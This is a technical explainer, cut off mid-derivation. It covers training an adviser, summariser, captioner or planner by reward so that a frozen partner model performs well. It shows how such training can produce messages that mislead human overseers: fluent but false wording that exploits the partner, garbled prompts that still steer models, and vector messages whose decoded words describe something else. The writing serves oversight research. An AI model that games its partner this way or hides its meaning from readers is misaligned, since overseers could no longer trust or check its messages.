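# Training a module to be useful to a frozen model: readability, exploitation and oversight

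## How a module is trained for a model that does not change

An AI system often uses one model to write something, such as a plan, a summary or a piece of advice, and a second model to read it and do the task. Engineers can improve such a system by training only the first model, judging what it writes only by how well the second model performs after reading it.

In this section, the module is the component being trained, the frozen partner is the unchanging model that reads the module's output, and the message is whatever passes from one to the other. "Frozen" means that the partner's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its response to any input, do not change while the module is being trained. The message is usually text, but it can also be an image, a goal or a set of vectors (lists of numbers that one network feeds to another).

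The procedure is easy to set up because it needs no examples of good messages and nobody has to grade the wording. However, a score for the partner's performance does not check whether a person would interpret a message as the partner does, so anyone who hopes to supervise the system by reading the messages between its parts may misunderstand them.

### Advisers, summarisers, captioners and planners

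The simplest case is an adviser to a closed commercial model. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to write a few sentences of advice on each task, then added the advice to the prompt of a model such as GPT-4o mini. They also built a version in which the closed model makes a first attempt, the adviser comments on it and the closed model revises. On long software-repair tasks, the adviser wrote new advice after every five actions.

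In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, Berthon and van der Schaar (2025) trained a module, a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, to write summaries for a frozen model. The module read a simulated pupil's answers to 50 arithmetic questions and wrote a short summary of what the pupil had mastered. The frozen model, a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, then predicted from that summary alone whether the pupil would answer each of 20 further questions correctly.

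Captioners were trained this way earlier. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2023) trained a captioner to write captions from which a frozen CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, could pick the described picture out of 100. *CapRL* (2025) replaces CLIP with a text-only language model, which answers multiple-choice questions about the picture from the caption alone.

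When the module is a planner, its message is an instruction to act. In *CODA* (2025), the module writes plans for operating a computer, and a frozen executor turns each plan into a click or typed text. The score depends on how closely that action matches one labelled as correct. *MATCH* (2026) divides navigation in a similar way between a planner, which chooses the larger moves, and a frozen controller, which carries them out. It fits the pattern only in part, because while the controller is frozen the planner learns by imitating a teacher's decisions and receives no reward.

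Some partners can do much more than others without the message. The adviser's partner sees the task and may well succeed unaided, but the summariser's reader never sees the pupil's answers, so anything it gets right beyond chance comes from the summary. *CapRL* enforces the same dependence on the message by filtering out questions that a model could answer without the picture.

### The objective

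Write x for the input of the task and m for the message. The module is then a probability distribution q(m | x): for each input, it assigns a probability to every message it might write. The partner is a second distribution, p(y | x, m), over outputs y given the input and the message. The task supplies a score s(x, y). The reward for a message is the average score of the partner's outputs after that message:

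R(x, m) = E[ s(x, y) ], where the partner draws y from p(y | x, m)

Training looks for the module that makes this reward as large as possible on average:

maximise over q: J(q) = E[ R(x, m) ], where the module draws m from q(m | x)

E stands for an average. In the second line, the average is over both the training inputs and the module's messages. When the partner has no access to x, as with the summariser, its distribution depends on the message and the question it is given.

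Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, define this objective for a planner that writes reasoning for a frozen executor. Their R is the probability, over the executor's randomness, that the program it produces passes its tests or that its mathematical answer is right. Their full method also grades the quality of the reasoning, but they trained another version, "Exec-only", on the executor's success alone, which is the pure form of the objective. Dessì and colleagues used a finer score than pass or fail. They took the logarithm of the probability that the matcher gave to the right picture, so a wrong match scored higher when the right picture had received more probability.

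The message affects the score only through y. The score has no separate terms for the message's truth, length or style unless someone adds them. Berthon and van der Schaar's general formula can include a length penalty and a term for required sections in the summary, but they rewarded only accuracy in the run with the frozen 27-billion-parameter reader.

### One training step

The usual way to pursue this objective is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from a numerical reward instead of correct answers. In one task from Asawa and colleagues, a named user wants a book review of a particular length, which neither model knows. The reward is 1 / (1 + |L − P| / P), where L is the length of the partner's review and P is the preferred length. Suppose P is 10 words.

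The module first samples several pieces of advice for the same request. The partner writes a review after each of them, and the scoring program counts the words. With four samples the result might look like this (the reward formula is theirs, the figures are invented):

| Gist of the advice | Length of the partner's review | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "About ten words" | 10 | 1.00 | +1.57 |
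| "A sentence or two" | 20 | 0.50 | +0.12 |
| "A short paragraph" | 40 | 0.25 | −0.61 |
| "Discuss the themes at length" | 110 | 0.09 | −1.07 |

The advantage in the last column is the reward minus the group's average (0.46), divided by the group's standard deviation (0.34). The update then changes the module's weights so that advice with a positive advantage becomes more probable and the rest less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The procedure never evaluates the advice as a piece of writing. "A sentence or two" becomes slightly more probable here, although it produced a review twice the intended length, because its reward was above the group's average. In later rounds, when most of the samples mention ten words or so, the same advice will earn a below-average reward and become less probable.

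This algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and most of the 2025 and 2026 systems described here use it. The older experiments used REINFORCE, an earlier algorithm that GRPO builds on. REINFORCE draws one message at a time and weights the update by the reward itself or, as in the captioning work of Dessì and colleagues, by the reward minus a running average of past rewards.

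Because the method subtracts the average reward of the group, all the advantages are zero when every message in a group earns the same reward, and the module learns nothing from that task. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran the unadvised partner five times on each of their 100 software-repair training problems before training, and kept only the 56 that it solved at least once.

Han and colleagues also prove that any quantity that is constant for a given problem cancels out. The partner's chance of success without a message is one such quantity, so rewarding the partner's success ranks the messages for a given problem in the same order as rewarding its improvement over working alone. This result is relevant to the concern that a capable executor can rescue a poor plan, which then receives a high reward. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) addresses this concern by running two executors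 of different ability, each with and without the plan, and rewarding the gain. Under a group-relative update, the ranking would change because of the second executor, not the comparison with and without the plan, since a plan that only one executor can use now receives a lower reward than a plan that helps both.

The partner's answers also vary from one run to the next, so a single answer gives a noisy estimate of R(x, m), and a useless message will sometimes receive a full reward. Averaging over N answers to the same message reduces this noise. For a pass-or-fail task, the variance of the estimate is then at most 1/(4N). But averaging also multiplies the calls to the partner by N, and Asawa and colleagues gave it up as too expensive. Han and colleagues tried one, three and five comparisons per message when they estimated the executor's improvement. The average scores on their code benchmarks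 were 53.8, 54.9 and 53.2 per cent, so more averaging did not consistently help, though differences of one or two points on one model are weak evidence either way.

### Backpropagating through the partner

Trial and scoring treats the partner as a sealed box. A more direct route exists when engineers hold the partner's weights and the message consists of continuous numbers. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how a small change in each quantity inside a network would change the final error. Engineers can run it along the whole chain, from the error back through the partner to the message, and from the message into the module:

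∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂m · ∂m/∂θ

L is the task error and θ is the module's weights. The middle factor, ∂y/∂m, is the partner's sensitivity to its input. Computing it exactly requires the partner's weights, but the update changes only θ. For a message of a thousand numbers, one backward pass gives the direction in which each number should move, whereas training with a reward gives a single number per attempt.

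Backpropagation does not work through text. A language model writes by picking one token (a word or a fragment of a word) after another from a fixed vocabulary, and there is no token a tenth of the way from "red" to "blue". Dessì and colleagues had access to CLIP's weights but still trained their captioner by reward, because no gradient could flow back through the choice of words. A module that passes vectors instead of text avoids this problem, but a human overseer can do less with its messages. Asawa and colleagues criticize IDPG, a 2022 system that generates vectors as a prompt for each input, because people cannot interpret those vectors.

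### The reference model and the KL penalty

A module that writes text usually starts as an ordinary language model, and training on reward changes the weights that hold its grammar and vocabulary. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) warned that this makes a model forget its core knowledge of language, and they added a training penalty to counteract the forgetting.

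The cost needs a standard of normal language, and the standard is the reference model: the module as it was before this training, which engineers keep as an unchanging copy. The KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) grows as the module's output distribution moves away from the copy's. With the penalty the objective becomes

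maximise over q: J(q) − β · KL(q ‖ q_ref)

KL(q ‖ q_ref) = E[ log q(m | x) − log q_ref(m | x) ], where the module draws m from q(m | x)

Suppose the module now writes a certain piece of advice with probability 1 in 100, and the reference model would have written it with probability 1 in 10,000. The difference of the logarithms is log 100, about 4.6. With β at 0.1, that message adds 0.46 to the quantity that the penalty averages, which is a lot when the best possible reward is 1. A message that both models are equally likely to write adds nothing. When β is 0, only the reward shapes the module's training, while a very large β keeps the module as it was at the start.

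Berthon and van der Schaar include a penalty of this form in the training formula for their summariser. Asawa and colleagues do not mention one for their advisers, but their table of settings lists only changes from their training software's defaults, so the software may have applied a penalty by default. Any comparison of how readable different modules' messages remain needs to account for which modules were trained with the penalty, and at what β.

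Lazaridou and colleagues also tried a stricter setup. A captioner with frozen weights proposed 20 captions for a picture, and the reward trained only a second component that chose among them. This training cannot produce a new way of writing, but it can still lead the component to favour odd captions among the 20.

### Why engineers freeze the partner

Researchers often have to train the module using only the frozen model's answers, because the companies that sell the strongest models let customers send and receive text but keep the weights to themselves.

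Calling a large commercial model thousands of times is expensive, even if the model is never updated. Asawa and colleagues estimate that 200 training tasks, with 20 passes over them and 8 pieces of advice per task, would take 32,000 calls and cost thousands of dollars. They trained the adviser with cheap models and then used it with stronger ones.

Freezing also preserves what the partner can already do. Further training on one task can make a model worse at others, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting, which cannot happen if the weights do not change. A bad message can still make the partner's answer worse, as an untrained adviser's messages did on a test of tax calculation.

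Han and colleagues hold the executor fixed so that any improvement must come from the reasoning it receives. In Berthon and van der Schaar's work, an off-the-shelf GPT-4o predicted a simulated pupil's answers with 98 per cent accuracy when given a perfect description of the pupil, so the room for improvement lay in the summary rather than in GPT-4o.

When a model's weights are available, keeping it frozen lowers performance compared with training it directly. On a translation task with an open model, Asawa and colleagues found that direct training raised the model's score from 31.2 to 42.4, while training an adviser for it raised the score to 39.0.

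### Frozen, co-trained and replaced partners

With a frozen partner, R(x, m) is a fixed function. A given message has the same effect on the partner and the same expected reward throughout. Training changes only which messages the module sends.

In co-training, the partner learns along with the module, so it no longer serves as a fixed reference. In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues compared co-training with training against a fixed partner, using a game in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick it. The joint listener kept learning during the game, adjusting after each round to pick the right picture from whatever the speaker had written. The fixed listener had learned beforehand from human captions chosen to tell the two pictures apart, and during the game it only supplied rewards. If the speaker begins to write "fire" for every bear, the joint listener can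 learn the new usage, and both then score full marks in a language that no English speaker would follow. The fixed listener still treats "fire" as it did before, so the speaker loses the round. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore expected the speaker's language to drift less with the fixed listener.

Some methods fall between the two, with a partner that stays frozen for a while and then changes. In *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026), an executor first learns to follow the plans of a frozen planner, and then the executor is frozen while the planner learns. The objective above holds exactly within each stage. Over the whole schedule, however, each model adapts to the other. The planner trains with an executor that has already learned its way of writing plans, which makes the method closer to a slow form of co-training. *MATCH* goes further and ends with a stage in which planner and controller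 learn at the same time, so only part of its training uses a frozen partner.

A replacement model that never learned from the module shares no habits with it, so wording that worked only on the predecessor stops earning reward. This can happen unplanned to an adviser to a commercial model when the provider replaces one version with another.

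## What usefulness to the partner leaves open

When the partner is frozen, the reward depends on the message only through what the partner does after reading it. This allows interface drift, meaning any change during training that moves the wording of messages, or their meaning to the partner, away from ordinary human use. Wording can drift in no particular direction because many different messages get the same reward, or it can drift toward an odd message because that message gets a higher reward than a plain one. These two causes need separate treatment, because a weak KL penalty can control the undirected drift and still allow drift toward the odd message with the higher reward.

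### Messages with equal rewards

Two messages that give the partner the same distribution over outputs have the same expected reward, however differently they read. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for such pairs in the open model Vicuna-7B. They took 100 ordinary prompts and collected 100 of the model's responses to each. A search program then altered a candidate prompt, token by token, to make those responses as probable as possible.

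For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the search found a string of word fragments ending in "of stars efect". The team measured the KL divergence between the model's responses to the original prompt and to its replacement, where zero would mean identical behaviour. The garbled string scored 4.4. GPT-4, which saw only the responses, guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?" This is a clear paraphrase of the original, but it scored 16.3. When the search started from GPT-4's guesses, it improved on them for about 92 of the 100 prompts.

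The match is close but not exact, and pieces of the original often survive in the garbled text. The search also used the model's weights to choose its changes. The experiment therefore shows that such messages exist, but not whether training by reward would find them. Later papers report similar results. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025), models given scrambled background text kept 82.0 per cent of their normal accuracy on one set of questions and 61.6 per cent on a set of mathematics problems. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) describes a compressed style of writing that people struggle to read but models can still use to answer questions.

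When two wordings earn equal rewards, chance can still shift training toward one of them. Messages with the same reward in the same group get the same advantage, so the shift comes from which messages happen to be sampled. Suppose "ten words, please" and "keep it to ten words" work equally well, and a group of four samples contains the first phrase and three failures. The update raises the probability of the first phrase, and because probabilities sum to one, the second phrase tends to lose some. The first phrase is then more likely to be sampled in the next round, and so more likely to gain again. Another run with different random draws could settle on the other phrase, or on a clumsier one that works just as well.

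*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) states this formally for pass-or-fail rewards. Infinitely many distributions reach the maximum reward, and the objective favours none of them over the others. A model that always repeats one correct output scores the same as a model that keeps the full variety of correct outputs. Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) built the extreme case, a speaker that began with 100 meaningless symbols and learned to combine them into ten-symbol messages from the listener's reward alone. It can communicate successfully, but nothing in its training ties a symbol to an English word.

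### Odd messages that earn more

Drift of this first kind leaves the score where it was. Other drift raises the score, and training then pursues it.

Suppose that, in a simpler version of the review-writing task, the module knows that the user wants ten words, but the partner tends to write fewer words than requested. When asked for ten words, the partner writes seven or eight, which earns about 0.80 under the reward formula given earlier. When asked for twelve, it writes nine or ten, which earns about 0.95. Training will therefore push the module towards writing "about twelve words". The message is fluent, and a person who reads it will conclude that the user wants twelve.

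This is a mild form of partner exploitation, which means gaining reward by getting the partner to respond in a way that the message's ordinary meaning does not justify. The user gets a better review. Only the person reading the messages is worse off, and no performance measure will detect this.

The two causes should produce different results across repeated runs. If the wording drifts because nothing constrains it, the runs should end with different phrases and similar scores. If an odd message earns a higher score, the runs should tend towards that same message and score higher. Both causes can be present in real training, because a phrase that spread by chance may later turn out to have a side effect that raises the score.

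### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL penalty acts on both causes, though not with the same force. The exact optimum makes the difference visible. Write q0 for the reference model's distribution (q_ref above) and consider a single input x. The task is to

maximise over q: Σ q(m) R(m) − β Σ q(m) log( q(m) / q0(m) ), subject to Σ q(m) = 1

where the sums run over all messages. The derivation is standard, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets it out in full. A multiplier λ enforces the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. At the optimum the derivative with respect to each q(m) is zero:

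R(m) − β ( log( q(m) / q0(m) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for log q(m) gives

log q(m) = log q0(m) + R(m)/β + constant

and taking exponentials gives

q*(m | x) = q0(m | x) · exp( R(x, m) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) sums the numerator over all messages, so the probabilities add up to one. Physicists call this the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets it as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

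For two messages a and b, Z(x) cancels:

q*(a) / q*(b) = ( q0(a) / q0(b) ) · exp( ( R(a) − R(b) ) / β )

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, so at any positive β the two messages keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model. At the optimum, then, even a very weak penalty prevents training from changing the relative probabilities of equally useful messages. Dymetman proves a related result for pass-or-fail rewards. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to its successful outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

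If the rewards differ, the strength of the penalty decides the matter. Message a becomes more probable than message b once

R(a) − R(b) > β · log( q0(b) / q0(a) )

The right-hand side is the penalty, in units of reward, for using a message that the reference model would seldom write. The penalty grows with the logarithm of rarity, so a message a million times rarer than the usual one incurs only three times the penalty of a message a hundred times rarer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also treats β as a penalty on moving away from the reference.

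### Three messages

The review task gives an example, with invented figures. The reference model nearly always writes the plain request. One time in a hundred it writes "twelve", and one time in a million it writes a string of gibberish that happens to make this partner produce exactly ten words. The last three columns give each message's probability at the optimum.

| Message | q0 | Reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.002 |
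|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear: "about ten words" | 0.989999 | 0.80 | 95.7% | 5.2% | almost 0 |
| Fluent, shifted meaning: "about twelve words" | 0.01 | 0.95 | 4.3% | 94.7% | almost 0 |
| Gibberish | 0.000001 | 1.00 | under 0.001% | 0.1% | almost 100% |

At β = 0.02, "twelve" gains 0.15 over the clear message and incurs a penalty of 0.02 × log 99, or about 0.09. Gibberish gains 0.20 but incurs a penalty of about 0.28. The clear message is the most probable of the three when β is above roughly 0.033. Gibberish is the most probable only when β is below about 0.0054, and "twelve" is the most probable between those values.

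A penalty strong enough to exclude gibberish can therefore let through a fluent but misleading message, because it penalizes improbable text and a misleading sentence can be fairly probable. The penalty does give some protection against untruth, since the reference model also receives the input and would seldom write "twelve" for a user who wants ten. But that protection depends on how reliably the reference model itself writes what is true.

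Which message overtakes the clear one first depends on the rewards. If "twelve" had earned 0.81 instead of 0.95, gibberish would have done so first, at a β of about 0.014. The lesson holds where fluent wording can achieve most of the gain that strange wording does, but there is no general proof that it can.

The example also assumes known rewards and complete optimisation. In practice, the module learns from noisy scores on the messages it happens to sample. Asawa and colleagues estimated 32,000 messages for training an adviser. Over that many messages, a model with these odds on every task would write the "twelve" kind about 320 times and would have roughly a 3 per cent chance of writing the gibberish even once. Limited sampling therefore also helps prevent gibberish, but it does hardly anything to prevent fluent misuse. This protection can weaken during training because the module's own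 distribution changes as it learns. A series of small steps, each slightly better rewarded than the last, could lead to wording that the reference model would practically never produce.

A real network may also be unable to represent the optimum. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One policy is right 93 per cent of the time and keeps the correct outputs in roughly the same proportions as the reference model. Another is right 98 per cent of the time but puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single output. On his figures, the second policy ranks higher once β falls below about 0.064. So lowering β in practice can push a module towards a few stock phrases, even though a tiny penalty preserves variety at the exact optimum.

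Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to reach the right one. Stock phrases of this sort result from failing to reach the target. "Twelve" wins at β = 0.02 because of the target itself, so more thorough training would only make that outcome more certain.

Researchers do use penalties this weak. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) set β at 0.01 for generating images and 0.02 for editing them, and Dymetman cites recent work on reasoning models that argues for dropping the penalty altogether. These values do not carry over directly to a module that writes advice, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward and on how the software adds up the penalty over a long output. Captioning experiments have partly measured how far wording moves in practice.

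### Freezing as a safeguard and as a fixed target

The case for freezing the partner is that it stops the two models from developing a private code, in which words carry information by a convention that other readers don't share, such as "fire" for every bear in the earlier example. Each message has to work through responses the partner already had. A language model learned most of those from human writing, so ordinary wording is often the easiest way to get a result.

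A partner that never changes also makes training steadier. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports that rewards varied much less with a frozen judge than with conventional reward models, and attributes this partly to the judge not drifting. The comparison also changed the form of the reward, so freezing may explain only part of the difference.

The frozen partner's steadiness also helps a module that exploits it. If a request for twelve words produces ten early in training, it will still produce ten at the end, and every update in between can reinforce the module's use of that error. The search by Melamed and colleagues relied on a fixed model in the same way. Korbak and colleagues point to a similar weakness in reward models, the networks that score text in place of human judges. These networks score some inputs too highly, and a language model that trains against them can learn to produce such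 inputs.

Co-training the partner with the module would not necessarily close these gaps, because a reward they share does not penalize a habit that solves the task. The partner could instead learn to treat "twelve" as "ten" more reliably. To remove the habit, engineers would have to change the partner for reasons unrelated to the module's success, for example by training it on human requests or by replacing it.

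Replacement has limits too, because models share some of their odd responses. Melamed and colleagues gave other models 100 garbled prompts found on Vicuna. GPT-4 judged whether each answer fitted the original prompt. Gemini Pro earned the top mark on 75 of them, GPT-4 itself on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. So a string that people can't read can still work on models other than the partner it was found on.

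Freezing the partner rules out conventions that the two models would have to build together, but not those that the module can discover alone. This tradeoff looks good for a text-writing module that learns by trial and reward, because such a module mostly tries messages close to ordinary language. The tradeoff is worse when the training method can use the partner's weights to search directly for odd responses, which depends largely on the kind of message the module sends.

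### The width of the channel

In the picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues, the listener chooses between two pictures, which takes one bit of information. The speaker with 100 symbols could send 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, different messages. Their captioner had a vocabulary of 2,685 words and captions of up to 25 words, which allows about 10⁸⁵ sequences, most of them not English. The more a channel can carry beyond what the task requires, the more ways there are to say the same thing to the partner, and the less the task restricts the wording.

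When the channel is very small, engineers can check every possible message. If a planner can choose only among eight named subgoals, they can send each one to the partner in many situations and record how the partner responds. But a small vocabulary isn't necessarily readable, as the speaker with 100 symbols shows. To make the symbols readable, people have to decide what each one means, and the partner has to learn those meanings before it is frozen.

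Free text allows far too many messages to test exhaustively, but each sentence has an ordinary meaning and a probability under a reference model, and either can serve as a standard of comparison. Holding messages to such a standard can make them less effective. When Melamed and colleagues penalised text that was not fluent, they lost part of the gain from strange wording but kept much of it. The penalised search matched the original prompt better than the unpenalised search did for only 30 per cent of prompts, but it beat GPT-4's readable guess for 81 per cent.

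Continuous vectors have no vocabulary, and each number in them can take a vast range of values. With backpropagation, the search for a useful message no longer depends on finding one by chance.

### Messages made of vectors

*INTACT* (Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues, 2026) trains a module of this kind, an encoder network with 107 million parameters. Its partner is a frozen language model with one to eight billion parameters. The encoder takes the partner's internal representation of a question and produces four vectors, which follow the question in the partner's input. The partner processes them, the encoder uses the updated representation to produce four more, and this repeats until there are 16. The partner then writes the rest of its reasoning and the answer as ordinary text.

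Training begins with questions that have worked solutions. The first four vectors replace the first written step, the first eight replace the first two, and so on. The partner processes the rest of the solution once after the written steps and once after the vectors, and training reduces the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token predictions. The vectors are never compared with the steps themselves, so any vectors that have the same effect on the partner's predictions are equally good by this measure. A second stage rewards correct final answers, again without changing the partner.

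The first stage also has a KL term. Unlike the KL penalty on a text-writing module, it compares the partner's predictions with and without the vectors, on text that the partner wrote with them. This keeps the partner's behaviour close to normal but leaves the form of the message free, because there is no reference model of normal vectors for identifying unusual ones. Removing the term for one partner lowered accuracy after the first stage on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 78.8 to 42.9 per cent.

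The full method raised the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter partner on those problems from 75.8 to 79.3 per cent. Two checks on the eight-billion-parameter partner indicate that the vectors carry specific information. After the first stage of training, accuracy was 84.4 per cent with the right vectors and 77.0 when the team shuffled the blocks of four. It was 70.9 with vectors made for a different question, slightly below the 72.3 with no vectors.

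It is unclear what that information is. Tire and colleagues state that people cannot directly interpret the vectors as the steps they replace. An overseer can still read the reasoning that the partner writes afterwards, but the opening steps have no text. Several other methods that Tire and colleagues review recover words from their vectors, though most of those methods also retrain the language model.

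The simplest way to recover words is to replace each vector with the word whose vector lies nearest. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, found that the result can be misleading. They studied continuous prompts, which are short sequences of vectors trained for one task and placed before every input to a frozen model. Their model was mostly a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They added a term to the usual training objective to pull the vectors towards the words of a text they chose. They used 62 such texts, some of which were instructions for other tasks and the rest random sentences.

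The prompts still worked. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, average accuracy fell only from 92.4 to 91.9 per cent, while the nearest words reproduced the irrelevant text almost perfectly. One prompt whose nearest words spelled out a line of code achieved 50.5 per cent accuracy in rating reviews on a five-point scale, compared with an average of 50.3 per cent for prompts without the extra term. Prompts whose nearest words correctly described the task did no better than the rest.

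The explanation is that infinitely many vectors share the same nearest word, and a deep network can respond very differently to vectors that lie close together. The effect was also stronger in larger models. On the film reviews, the loss of accuracy from matching an irrelevant text fell from 1.2 per cent in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 per cent in the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

Khashabi and colleagues deliberately steered their prompts towards misleading text, so their result shows that this can happen but not how often it does. Their prompts were also fixed for a whole task, whereas INTACT produces new vectors for each question. But they warn that if vectors are rewarded for readability as well as usefulness, training may find vectors that do the task but whose nearest words form a fluent sentence about something else. Like the KL penalty, such a reward favours fluent text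 whether or not the text describes what the partner will do.

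## Whether the messages stay readable

Supervision depends on legibility, the degree to which a competent human reader takes from a message what the partner takes from it. A message can be in good English without being legible. For example, a request for "about twelve words" can give a person the wrong idea of what a user wants. An experimenter can measure legibility by showing people a message, asking them to predict what the partner will do, and comparing their predictions with what it does.

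The test is too easy if people can guess the answer without the message. A programmer who has read the bug report may be able to predict the repair without the adviser's message, so a fair test measures how much the message improves people's predictions. The result also depends on what people are asked, since someone might predict the partner's next command but misjudge its purpose.

### Fluency, truth and completeness

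A message can be readable without being fluent. For example, a programmer and a coding model would do much the same things after reading "grep statistics, check init, rerun tests" (grep searches files for a piece of text).

A legible message can also be false. Suppose a plan places a fault in line 40 of a program when the fault is in line 60. The plan is still legible if a person and the partner both turn to line 40 after reading it. An overseer can at least check whether such a message is true, because the overseer knows how the partner interpreted it.

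A readable message can still be incomplete. If a captioner writes "a dog" under a photograph of a dog biting a postman, the person and the partner understand the caption the same way, but neither learns about the bite.

### Three kinds of drift

In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues sorted interface drift into structural, semantic and pragmatic drift, and proposed ways to measure each. Earlier work had described the first two, and they added the third. The examples come from their experiments with speakers that describe pictures to a listener.

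| Kind of drift | What goes wrong | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | The message loses fluency | "it is camping camping […] camping" | Log probability of the message under a general language model |
| Semantic | The message is no longer true of the picture | "the tent is in the tree", with "tree" standing for the ground | Log probability under a language model that also receives the picture; overlap with the words of human captions |
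| Pragmatic | People and the partner interpret the message differently | "Mike has a hat", when this is true of both pictures | The listener's success rate minus people's success rate |

Only pragmatic drift makes messages less legible by definition. The other two kinds of drift often do so too, but an ungrammatical sentence can still be clear, and a false one can mislead a person and the partner in the same way.

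The measures of structural and semantic drift run automatically. The two log probabilities need only the message and, for semantic drift, the target picture, while the overlap measure also needs human captions of that picture. The measure of pragmatic drift needs people and is rough. It compares two averages, so it can miss cases where people and the listener misunderstand different messages equally often. There may also be some drift even when the difference is zero, because people were better than the listener at this game when the language was ordinary English. When the speaker sent a random human caption, so that there was no drift, a listener trained on such captions picked the right picture 74 per cent of the time and people 81 per cent, a difference of −7 points.

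### The picture game

The game used 10,000 synthetic pictures, each with about six human captions. Both players received the target picture and a distractor picture, but only the speaker was told which was the target. Both got a reward of 1 if the listener picked the target and −1 if it did not. The results below come from 1,000 difficult pairs of similar pictures.

To see how well English worked in this game, Lazaridou and colleagues first had people play both roles, using only the existing captions. When the human speaker picked one of the target's captions at random, the human listener chose correctly in 81 per cent of difficult rounds. When the speaker could see both pictures and choose a caption to tell them apart, the listener was correct in 97 per cent. Each figure comes from only 50 rounds, but together they show that a speaker can get better at the game while still using human language.

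The team then trained several kinds of speaker. One learned from the listener's reward alone, starting with meaningless symbols. Another learned only from human captions. The team also fine-tuned two copies of that captioner on the reward, one with a KL penalty and one without. A mixed speaker learned from the reward and human captions at the same time. The last two speakers were rerankers, which choose among captions written by a fixed captioner.

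In the first round of experiments, every speaker was trained together with a listener. The team tested each speaker's messages on that listener, on the fixed listener (used here only for testing), and on people, collecting 400 human judgements per speaker.

| Speaker | Co-trained listener | Fixed listener | People | Log probability of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, from scratch | 98% | – | 50% | – |
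| Captioner, no reward | 77% | 73% | 78% | −8.63 |
| Captioner with reward, no KL penalty | 82% | 63% | 62% | −442.00 |
| Captioner with reward and KL penalty | 79% | 77% | 69% | −11.75 |
| Mixed training, low weight on captions | 94% | 71% | 71% | −18.08 |
| Product reranker | 92% | 81% | 81% | −10.18 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 83% | 84% | 86% | −10.02 |

The speaker trained from scratch had the best score with its own listener, but people who read its messages did no better than chance. A high score with a co-trained listener therefore does not show that people can understand the messages.

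### The collapse without a KL penalty

The captioner that received the reward without a KL penalty stopped writing English. Its messages had a log probability of −442, compared with about −9 for the same captioner before the reward. This measure adds up the log probabilities of the words, so longer messages score lower, but even at the maximum length of 25 words, −442 averages about −18 per word, a probability of roughly one in 50 million. The messages shared no three-word sequence with the human captions. The co-trained listener still picked the right picture 82 per cent of the time.

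The KL penalty repaired most of the damage to the grammar, raising the log probability to −11.75. It helped people's understanding much less, raising their success rate from 62 to 69 per cent, nine points below the 78 per cent they achieved with the captioner that had never received a reward. With 400 judgements for each speaker, chance alone could explain a difference of about six points. The two speakers appeared in separate sessions, so differences between groups of annotators may also have contributed. Even so, there is no sign that the reward training helped people understand the messages, and it probably made the messages harder to understand.

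In other comparisons from the same experiment, a large gain in fluency also brought no visible gain in people's understanding. Giving human captions ten times more weight in the mixed training raised the log probability from −18.08 to −10.68, while people's success fell from 71 to 69 per cent. Adding the captioner's own probabilities to the product reranker made its messages more fluent, while people's success fell from 81 to 78 per cent. Both declines are small enough to be due to chance.

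Within a single speaker's output, the automatic measures sometimes predicted which messages people would interpret correctly. Single-word overlap with human captions did so for six of the nine speakers measured, log probability under the general language model for three, and log probability under the model that received the picture for none. No measure was predictive for the noisy-channel reranker, whose messages people understood best.

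### Choosing among ready-made captions

The two rerankers differ in how they score the 20 captions that the frozen captioner draws for each target picture.

The product reranker multiplies two quantities for each caption s:

score(s) ∝ p_task(s | both pictures, target) · p_caption(s | target picture)^λ

The reward trains the task term, which can depend on the distractor. The caption term is the frozen captioner's probability for the sentence, and λ sets its weight. The version in the table uses λ = 0, so the captioner supplies the candidates but doesn't affect the choice among them.

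The noisy-channel reranker replaces the task term with an estimate of how a listener would react:

score(s) ∝ p(target | s, both pictures) · p_caption(s | target picture)

This speaker chooses a caption that is both natural for the target and likely to lead a listener to pick the target over the distractor. It has no access to the real listener's probabilities, so it builds its own model of the listener from the rewards.

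The design puts a firm limit on structural drift. A reranker can send a caption only if the caption appears among the 20 draws. If the captioner writes a message m with probability q0(m), the chance of seeing m at least once in 20 draws is at most 20 times as large, so

q(m) ≤ 20 · q0(m)

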